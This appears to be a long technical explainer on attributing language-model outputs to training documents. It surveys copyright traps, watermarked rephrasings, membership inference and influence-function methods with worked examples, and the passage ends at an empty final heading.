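Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so that they could recognize copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method with language models in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted made-up passages into public-domain books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on a corpus that included those books. They then compared the model's loss on these traps with its loss on similar passages left out of the corpus.

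The traps had to be long and repeated often. The best test reached an AUC of 0.748 for 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times in a book, but 0.639 with 100 repetitions. With 25-token traps, even 1,000 repetitions gave only 0.557. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap contain 100,000 tokens, about as many as the average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues did not report a false-positive rate, so their results don't show how often a publisher would wrongly accuse a developer.

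A news site could spread the copies over many articles and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected a trap from an invisible part of a page. But an extractor that keeps only the main text might discard it, and deduplicating repeated passages would remove most copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that vary slightly from copy to copy so that they survive deduplication. According to the paper, a developer who looked for the traps could probably still remove them.

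Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, avoid inserting nonsense. A language model rewrites each article several times, and each time a different secret key slightly shifts its choice of words. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. A model that has never trained on the released versions should have no general preference for them. For article $i$, the test compares the perplexity of the released version $q_i'$ with the average for $m$ private versions:

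$$d_i = \text{PPL}(q_i') - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(q_{i,j}'')$$

Training on the released versions should lower their perplexity and make $d_i$ negative on average. Because each article is compared only with other versions of itself, it doesn't matter that some articles are easier to predict than others. The private versions also provide the unseen texts that dataset inference requires.

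Rastogi and colleagues continued training a model with a billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens, including four rewritten sets of test questions. Each set occurred once and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. The method detected all four, with p-values of 0.0007 or less, while ordinary membership tests on the same texts did no better than guessing. It also detected 44 posts from a newsletter, with a p-value of 0.0024. In twelve checks on texts the model had not trained on, no p-value fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, though one came close at 0.07.

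A newspaper would have to publish the rewritten articles in place of its own. When 40 researchers' abstracts were rewritten this way, the researchers accepted or preferred 28 of the new versions and wanted changes to the other 12. The method can't help with articles that are already online, and it needs token probabilities. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a scheme that plants secret pairs of words through light rephrasing and is meant to work without access to the model's internals.

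Marked versions could also help show which copy of a story a model trained on, which ordinary membership tests can't do. Suppose the Chronicle put one version of each story on its website and sent a differently worded version to a licensed developer. The two would affect the weights differently, so a test might distinguish them. The experiments in *STAMP Your Content* don't cover this use, and copies on other sites could confuse the result.

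### What a positive result establishes

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The full training corpus | An answer shares wording with a training document |
| Copilot code referencing | An index of public code | Suggested code matches a public file |
| Membership inference | The model's token probabilities | A text was probably in the training data |
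| Dataset inference | Usually token probabilities, and similar unseen texts | At least part of a collection was probably in the training data |
| Traps and watermarked rephrasings | Usually token probabilities, and markers planted before publication | The marked text was probably in the training data |

Only the first two of the five methods start from a particular output. A publisher could prove that its whole archive was in the training data and still not know whether the archive affected the answer about the bridge.

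None of these methods lets the model itself name a source. A separate program does the checking, using an index or a comparison the model can't access. A license could help by requiring the developer to search its corpus or provide token probabilities, but permission to train doesn't include either.

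## How influence functions trace an output to training documents

To find out whether the Chronicle's story affected a particular answer, someone would have to train a second model on everything except the story and compare the two. The difference is the story's leave-one-out effect. If $\theta$ stands for the original model's weights and $\theta_{-d}$ for the weights after training without document $d$, the effect on a query $q$ is

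$$\Delta_d(q) = L(q;\theta_{-d}) - L(q;\theta)$$

Here the query is a question and the model's answer, such as "When did the Mill Street bridge close?" and "May 4". The loss counts only the answer's tokens. A positive effect means the model would give this answer a lower probability if it had not been trained on the story, so the story contributed to the answer.

Nobody can measure this for every document. The *Olmo 3* training mix has 3.87 billion documents, so it would take 3.87 billion training runs. A single pass over a pretraining corpus often costs more than $1 million (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*). At $1 million each, the runs would cost nearly $4 quadrillion. Even one run per document would not be enough, because training is partly random and two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023,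 *TRAK*). A careful tester would average several runs for each document.

### Deriving the formula

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without retraining. They come from statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. The method starts with giving a document slightly more or less weight, which is a smaller change than removing it.

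Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest possible average loss over $n$ documents:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(d_i;\theta)$$

At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $\nabla J(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to document $d$. The lowest point moves to new weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the slope of the new total is zero:

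$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(d;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the new weights are close to the old ones. The first term is then approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how fast the slope of $J$ changes as the weights move. In the second term, the document's gradient is almost the same as at the old weights, so we can write it as $g_d = \nabla L(d;\hat\theta)$. This gives

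$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_d$$

Each document starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. To convert the change in the weights into a change in the query's loss, multiply it by the query's own gradient, $g_q$:

$$\Delta_d(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_q^\top H^{-1} g_d$$

The training gradient $g_d$ measures how training on the document changes the weights. It is small when the model already predicts the text well, so a routine weather forecast usually has less influence than a surprising report. The query gradient $g_q$ measures how changes to the weights affect the probability of the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from the document makes the answer more likely.

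The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. In directions where changing the weights would raise the loss on many other documents, the average loss curves steeply, and removing one document moves the weights very little. If both gradients equal 1 in each of two directions, and the curvature is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, then the first direction adds 0.1 to the product and the second adds 10. A fact that only one newspaper reported would probably depend more on directions like the second, because changing the weights there would raise the loss on few other documents.

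Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out of the calculation, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a particular 7, but many of those images actually made the model less likely to recognize it.

### A worked example

The smallest possible model has one weight, $\theta$, which estimates a typical value for a set of numbers. Its training data are 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 3$. The slope of the loss on $x$ is $\theta - x$, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$.

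To predict what happens without the 6, take its gradient, $3 - 6 = -3$. The predicted change in the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$$

which would move it from 3 to 2. The mean of the two remaining numbers is actually 1.5.

Now suppose the query is the number 1. Its gradient is $3 - 1 = 2$, so the predicted change in its loss is $2 \times (-1) = -2$. The loss actually falls from $\frac{1}{2}(3-1)^2 = 2$ to $\frac{1}{2}(1.5-1)^2 = 0.125$, a change of −1.875. Both changes are negative because the 6 was pulling the estimate away from 1.

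The prediction for the loss is fairly good only because two errors partly cancel. The formula uses the curvature from all three numbers, but only two remain after the 6 is removed, so the estimate moves 1.5 instead of the predicted 1. The formula also assumes that the query's loss keeps falling at its initial slope of 2, but the slope flattens as the estimate approaches 1. With the correct move and a constant slope, the predicted change would have been −3.

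Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the true move is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted one, and the slope changes less over a smaller move. With a thousand copies each of 1, 2 and 6, removing one 6 changes the query's loss by −0.00200017, compared with a predicted change of −0.002. The error is less than one part in 10,000, although each number now has very little effect.

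### Cheaper versions

A language model's Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. With 8 billion weights, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or about 128 exabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided building it by repeatedly computing its product with a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer can require thousands of multiplications for every query.

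Training gradients also require a lot of storage or repeated computation. Each document's gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, which is about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits per number. Storing the gradients for a million articles would take 16,000 terabytes. A developer who didn't store them would have to recompute them for each new set of queries.

The simplest shortcut is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. This assumes that every direction is equally easy to move in, which is true in the toy case but not for the handwritten digits. Long documents can also rank high just because their gradients are large, so many versions first scale all gradients to the same size.

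*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) kept the Hessian but approximated it with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the model separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part from two tables of 16.8 million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the error signals at its outputs. The method then measures the size of the gradients along the main directions in these tables and uses the measurements to correct the approximation. These calculations are done once per model, and the result can be reused for every query.

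The researchers applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. They analyzed only the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the weights, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. But attention layers can matter too. In a test on a very small model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention weights were a quarter of the weights analyzed and accounted for 14.5% of the influence.

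EK-FAC does not reduce the compute needed for the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues estimated that computing them for a whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried a keyword search that kept 10,000 passages per query, but it could miss influential passages that shared few words with the answer. They also compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. In most of their experiments they searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

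### Storing compressed gradients

Another approach shrinks each gradient enough to store it. The program multiplies the gradient by a random matrix $P$, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand while approximately preserving how similar any two gradients are. The influence formula then works on the short versions:

$$(P g_q)^\top (P H P^\top)^{-1} (P g_d)$$

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, approximates the model as linear near its final weights, then uses a random matrix to shrink each gradient to a shorter list of numbers. It averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero. The largest language model they tested had 300 million weights. Choe and colleagues calculate that for an 8-billion-weight model, a random matrix that produced about 4,000 numbers per gradient would take up 128 terabytes.

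Their own method, LoGra, reduces this to about 1 gigabyte. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs, which are both much shorter lists of numbers. LoGra compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. If it shortens each list from 4,096 numbers to 64, the result has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ numbers instead of 16.8 million.

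Choe and colleagues tested LoGra with Llama 3 8B on a billion tokens of web text, and the stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to compare the same text with 256 queries, or about $45,000 at the $4 an hour they cite. At the speeds they report, LoGra would need about 59 hours to store the gradients once, and then less than two hours for the 256 queries.

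Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, went furthest in covering a real pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, searched everything an 8-billion-weight model had trained on: 365 million passages from C4, with 160 billion tokens. It converts each gradient $g$ into a shorter vector $v$ and compares the directions of two such vectors:

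$$v = R^{-1/2} P \frac{g}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(d,q) = \frac{v_d \cdot v_q}{\lVert v_d\rVert\, \lVert v_q\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ stops weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the comparison. $P$ then reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the Hessian and also reduces the effect of features the queries share. If every question has the form "X is located in the following country", for example, the method should find documents about X instead of documents with similar phrasing. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors keeps long passages from ranking high just for being long.

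After that last step, the score always lies between −1 and 1. It can rank documents, but it no longer estimates how much the answer's loss would change if one of them were left out of training.

| Method | Largest language model in these studies | Text searched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 300 million weights | A fine-tuning dataset | Training several models |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion weights | About 5 billion tokens | Computing gradients again for new queries |
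| LoGra | 8 billion weights | 1 billion tokens | 3.5 terabytes of storage |
| TrackStar | 8 billion weights | 160 billion tokens | 87 terabytes of storage |

### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that the weights minimize the average loss. Developers stop training language models well before that point, because continuing would be expensive and could make the model fit its training data too closely. The slope of the loss is therefore not zero, so it is unclear what the formula measures.

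The toy model shows how this can go wrong if its estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number in turn, instead of being set to the exact mean. If the numbers arrive in the order 1, 2, 6, the estimate goes to 0.5, 1.25 and 3.625. Without the 6 it would end at 1.25, so the 6 raised it by 2.375. If the 6 comes first, the estimate ends at 2, and the 6 raised it by only 0.75 because the later numbers undid most of its effect. But the influence formula, applied to the two final estimates, gives 0.79 for the late 6 and 1.33 for the early one, so it wrongly ranks the early 6 as more influential. Language models are trained in much smaller steps, but the formula still takes no account of when in training a document was used.

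The derivation also requires a positive definite Hessian, meaning that the average loss curves upward in every direction. A language model has so many weights that changing some combinations of them barely affects the loss. The curvature in those directions is close to zero, and dividing by it gives very large numbers. Before training has converged, the curvature can be negative in some directions, which reverses the sign of a document's influence in those directions.

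Researchers usually deal with this by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adding a constant, called damping, to every curvature. For a curvature of 0.001, damping of 0.1 reduces the inverse from 1,000 to 9.9. This stabilizes the calculation but also changes what it estimates.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the formula approximates. As Grosse and colleagues describe it, this is the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one document better or worse, while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. For the bridge story, the formula estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit the story better or worse. This may differ from how the model would have turned out if it had never been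 trained on the story. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this kind of adjustment, but left open how well the adjustment reflects what happens in training.

### Documents that act together

Even an exact leave-one-out effect measures only the removal of a single document. Most attribution methods estimate the effect of a group by adding up the effects of its individual documents, which can be badly wrong. In the toy case, removing the 2 raises the mean by 0.5, and removing the 6 lowers it by 1.5. Adding these effects gives a drop of 1, but removing both numbers leaves only the 1, so the mean actually drops by 2.

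Copies of the same story are a harder case. If forty copies remain in the training data, each could have a leave-one-out effect near zero because the other thirty-nine contain the same date. But the model might be unable to give the date if all forty were removed. A payment scheme that added up these individual effects could then pay almost nothing for a fact that many newspapers reported.

Grosse and colleagues saw signs that most answers have many sources. They measured influence as the change in the logarithm of an answer's probability, so a score of 1 means adding one copy of a passage would multiply the probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

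Nor can an influence score tell a licensed copy from an identical scraped one, since both have the same gradient.

### Following the training run

Some methods avoid assuming convergence by tracing a document's effect through training. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. MAGIC records enough of a training run to work backward through every update, from the query's loss to the weight of each document. In the toy case, this would show that later numbers had undone most of the early 6's effect. SOURCE takes less computation because it divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

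Both methods need copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen often publish only the final weights, so outsiders can use these methods only on further training they do themselves. Checkpoints also take up storage space. Quirke and colleagues' faster version of MAGIC needs a number of saved states that grows with the square root of the number of updates. For a run of 700,000 updates, like that of the larger *Olmo 3* model, the square root is about 840. Their largest example with MAGIC was much smaller. They trained a 7-billion-weight model further on 130 million tokens, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

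Bayesian influence functions keep to the finished model but avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many slightly different versions of the weights near the final ones and record the loss of each version on the document and on the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the document supports the answer. The estimated effect of removing it is the covariance of the two losses:

$$\Delta_d(q) \approx \text{Cov}\big(L(d;\theta),\, L(q;\theta)\big)$$

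In the toy case, if the sampled estimates are spread around 3 with a variance of one third, the covariance is −1.94, close to the influence function's −2. But the program has to compute the loss on every document for many versions of the model.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) also run the test in reverse in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly train one copy of the model to make an answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. This needs no gradients for the training passages, but each new answer requires two more passes over the whole corpus. They tested the method on small models trained on at most 230 million tokens.

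### Who could run these methods

All these methods need the model's weights, which a publisher who uses a commercial chatbot doesn't have. The tester also needs the full training corpus to rank the Chronicle's story against everything else the model learned from. Few people outside the developer have both unless the model is fully open, as Olmo is.

With an open-weight model, a publisher could at least score its own archive. But the formula gives a score to any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so a high score for the bridge story wouldn't show that the story was in the training data. Choe and colleagues didn't have Llama's corpus either, so they searched a public collection of web text that they assumed was mostly included in it.

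New software has made large models easier to analyze. Bergson, an open-source library that Quirke and colleagues released in June 2026, can run gradient similarity on a model with 72 billion weights, using one machine with eight A100 processors. With EK-FAC, it can run on models with up to 14 billion weights. It can't yet handle the separate experts in some recent mixture-of-experts models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on a model with 110 billion weights, using four newer H200 processors.

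However, each of those 110-billion-weight runs searched only 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. A corpus like FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, is about 57 million times as large. The compressed gradients for such a corpus would fill about 52,000 terabytes at LoGra's rate of 3.5 terabytes per billion tokens, or about 8,000 terabytes at TrackStar's rate. Storing the larger amount would cost about $14 million a year at the price Choe and colleagues give, 3 cents per terabyte per hour. The developer would also have to pay for computing the gradients, which takes roughly as much work as another pass of training. A large AI company could probably afford this, though it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

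Bergson can also save gradients while a model trains, which Quirke and colleagues estimate adds 17% to the running time. But the weights keep changing during training, so these aren't the gradients the influence formula requires.

Indexing only licensed text would take much less storage. An archive of a million 1,000-token articles would need about 3.5 terabytes at LoGra's rate. The developer could then rank the licensed articles by their influence on each answer, but it couldn't tell whether an unlicensed page had influenced the answer more than any of them.

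## How well influence scores find the right documents

Checking an influence score requires retraining the model, which influence functions are designed to avoid. Researchers have therefore tested the scores on small models, over short periods of extra training, or for many documents at once. In these tests, high-scoring documents are usually related to the model's answer, but many don't state it.

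### Removing facts and retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the most direct test so far on pretraining data. It had three steps:

1. They removed the training sentences that carried a property, such as a fact or a grammatical pattern.
2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably taught the model those items.
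3. They computed influence scores for these items in the full model and checked whether the top-ranked sentences carried the property.

Each fact linked two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers removed every sentence that named both. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless the corpus mentioned that entity 30,000 times or more. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings.

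Each search covered about 5 million sentences. To cancel out general text about a subject, the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{“Paris is in France”}) - I(z, \text{“Paris is in Germany”})$$

They tried gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. The table shows the best result for each property.

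| Property | Training text | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---:|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Common Corpus | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Common Corpus | 30% |
| Facts | Common Corpus | 35% |
| Facts | Wikipedia | 26% |

Common Corpus is a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. Two other grammatical patterns reached at most 51%. The 86% is based on fairly few test items, because removing the "there are" sentences lowered the model's accuracy on that pattern by only about 7 percentage points.

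For facts, 26% is far better than chance, since very few of the 5 million sentences name both entities. But most of the top ten sentences still lacked the fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top sentences named both entities and 66% named only one, such as Paris without France. About 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scoring method, which scales gradients to the same size and so gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

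The filtered models also still answered many questions correctly after the removal. The full Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 questions whose facts its corpus supported, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of these. For Common Corpus, the filtered model failed on 52 of the roughly 113 that the full model had answered correctly. The filter may have missed unusual names for some entities. A model can also guess, for example by choosing a common answer or relying on related facts. Each question had about 32 possible answers on average, so guessing was easier than it would be for the date of a bridge closure.

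The researchers trained each of these models only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different percentages. The models were also about the size of GPT-2, with at most a few hundred million weights, so the results may not carry over to a commercial chatbot with a thousand times as many.

### Why an influential document need not state the fact

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger model when they compared TrackStar with BM25 keyword search on 5,415 facts. Both methods searched the full training data of the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers used another model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

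| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that moved the model toward a fact, but worse at finding passages that stated it. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar chose had more effect (+0.90%) than those labeled as stating the fact (+0.52%).

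The test in the last column favors TrackStar, however, because a training step on a passage moves the weights along that passage's gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by how well their gradients match the answer's. Adding a step on a passage at the end of training also differs from leaving the passage out from the start. The result therefore shows that passages can affect an answer without stating it, but not that the model originally learned the answer from them.

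Passages can have this effect because an answer's probability depends on more than one piece of knowledge. For the bridge closure,

$$p(\text{May 4}) = p(\text{May}) \times p(\text{4} \mid \text{May})$$

Suppose pages about spring roadworks raise the probability of "May" from 0.2 to 0.4, while the probability of "4" after "May" stays at 0.5. The probability of the whole answer, "May 4", doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, although none of those pages mentions the bridge.

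Chang and colleagues found that some top passages were related to the answer without stating it. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, which may have helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a passage about a comics podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

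Passages that state a fact can have small gradients by the end of training. Once a model has learned that Munich is in Germany, another passage with the same information changes the model little. The final gradient then understates how much such passages contributed earlier.

A model can give some answers without depending on any document that states them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents for two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems.

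For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the math problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure on them. The documents were only a sample of the training data, so some documents that stated the answers may have been missing.

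For the math problems, the influential documents often explained a method. When the models calculated the slope of a line, pages with the formula or code for computing it ranked highly, though they usually used different numbers from the problem. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. A publisher of math textbooks could therefore influence thousands of answers that appear nowhere in its books. Questions about a newspaper's reporting are more like the factual questions, where a particular document is more likely to matter.

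### Predicting the effect of retraining

Researchers can avoid judging which documents look relevant by testing whether scores predict what retraining would do. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A tester picks random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ of the training data and trains a new model on each. For each subset, the tester adds up the attribution scores $\tau_d$ of its documents and compares the totals with the retrained models' actual results $f(S_k)$:

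$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[\textstyle\sum_{d \in S_k} \tau_d\big]_{k=1}^{K},\; \big[f(S_k)\big]_{k=1}^{K}\Big)$$

Here $f(S_k)$ could be the logarithm of the probability that the retrained model gives to "May 4". The function $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose the training data consists of the Chronicle's story, a blog post with the same date, and a weather forecast. A method gives them scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The tester trains a model on each pair:

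| Training documents | Sum of scores | Actual log-probability of "May 4" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chronicle and blog | 0.7 | −1.00 |
| Chronicle and forecast | 0.5 | −1.40 |
| Blog and forecast | 0.2 | −1.42 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the LDS is a perfect 1. But replacing the Chronicle's story with the blog post, while keeping the forecast, changes the result by only 0.02. The two documents contributed almost equally, although the method gave the Chronicle two and a half times the blog's score. A high LDS shows that the scores rank subsets correctly, but it gives little guidance on how to divide credit.

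The LDS also requires hundreds of training runs, so researchers can use it only on fairly small models (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *DATE-LM*).

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) had the highest LDS in a recent comparison on pretraining data, without using gradients of the weights. The method assigns each training example to several overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the values inside the model that imitates the effect of training on that subset. To trace an answer, it applies the adjustments one at a time and checks which ones make the answer more likely. If the subsets for those adjustments all contain the bridge story, the story is a likely source. In the comparison, which used models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE ran more than 12 times as fast as the best competing methods.

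STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter for any answer and that their effects add up, and its training penalizes effects that don't. A date that forty newspapers reported could violate both assumptions. STRIDE's high LDS is therefore good evidence that it can predict the effect of removing a random part of a corpus, but weaker evidence that it can pick out one newspaper's contribution to a shared fact.

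Methods that follow the training run have also improved, though their accuracy depends heavily on how the model was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left single examples out of one training update, continued training as before, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. They found that existing methods assume a simpler update rule than AdamW, which developers usually use.

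Correcting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-weight Llama model, both at the lowest learning rate tested. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 for Llama. Accuracy also fell when more updates followed the one that contained the example. Pretraining typically uses higher learning rates and far more updates than these experiments, so errors would probably be larger for an article a model saw early in pretraining.

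### Tests with known sources

Another way to test attribution is to teach a model something new, so the tester knows which documents contain it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one.

Most influence methods did badly even when only one document stated each fact. TRAK and EK-FAC did well in that case but got worse when many documents stated the same fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in its top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the questions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts contained unusual names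 that were easy to search for.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the way the methods score a whole document. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and the methods average them together with all the others. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a word the probability $p$, the word's gradient is

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\, \nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

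Once the model has learned the date and predicts "4" with a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that word's gradient to 1% of the gradient of $L_{\text{odds}}$. Less predictable words elsewhere in the story then count much more than the word that states the date. Yu and colleagues switched to $L_{\text{odds}}$ and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

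They then tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts, by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. In the largest removal, taking out the documents TRAK had selected lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the new one. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can find documents that matter, and it suggests that some of the poor results in other studies come from fixable choices. But the tests used single-token answers and models that had learned the facts in extra training, where there are far fewer documents to choose among than in pretraining.

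Earlier results with extra training were much less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, trained two 7-billion-weight models on a mixture of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then tested whether influence methods could identify the examples that had caused a harmful response. For a Llama 2 model, the best of three influence methods identified a harmful example only 7.3% of the time. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal values for two texts, was right 97.7% of the time.

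Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and the fact that a large change in a model's weights need not change what it writes. The last would be a problem even if influence were calculated perfectly. But their test counted an example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the response, which favors a method that looks for similar texts. Comparing internal values did poorly throughout the tests by Yu and colleagues, so it isn't a reliable replacement. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies, including the one by Li and colleagues, in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

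Results also depend on the task. DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, tests attribution methods on choosing useful training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. For choosing pretraining data, a simple classifier that rated how educational a page was did about as well as the attribution methods or better.

To test fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training text so that it shared fewer words with the questions. For example, they might replace Microsoft with Google, which taught the model a false fact. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, BM25 then found 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while gradient similarity found 63%. Keyword search therefore did well in the other studies partly because the questions and the supporting documents used the same names. A newspaper story about the Mill Street bridge would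 usually share names with a question about it, so BM25 would be a sensible first step for a publisher who only wants to find a supporting article.

### Wording and meaning

Similar wording can also mislead influence methods. In another DATE-LM test, the training data contained toxic examples and safe refusals that looked like them. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, adding the refusals lowered one attribution method's score from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of a classifier built to detect toxic text fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

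In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing a single answer encourages such mistakes, because the method picks out whatever affects those exact words. They instead trace a direction in the model's internal values that represents a trait, such as "evil" or flattery. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait more than with ordinary influence functions. A simplified version was about 20 times as fast. This approach could help a developer find the source of an unwanted trait, but it would probably help a newspaper less, because a model is unlikely to have a usable direction for a single fact, such as the date a bridge closed.

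Influence scores may depend less on shared wording in larger models. Grosse and colleagues reported that the most influential passages for larger models had a more abstract connection to the output, while those for smaller models more often shared its words. Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents often answered an English question in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, which shared wording can't easily explain. Chang and colleagues found that the documents TrackStar retrieved were more likely to state the fact as the models grew and trained for longer. These results give some reason to expect better attribution in larger models than in the GPT-2-sized ones that Sindlinger and colleagues used. But nobody has repeated the removal test on larger models, and a more abstract connection could make it harder for a publisher to recognize why its article ranked highly.

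### What a publisher could infer

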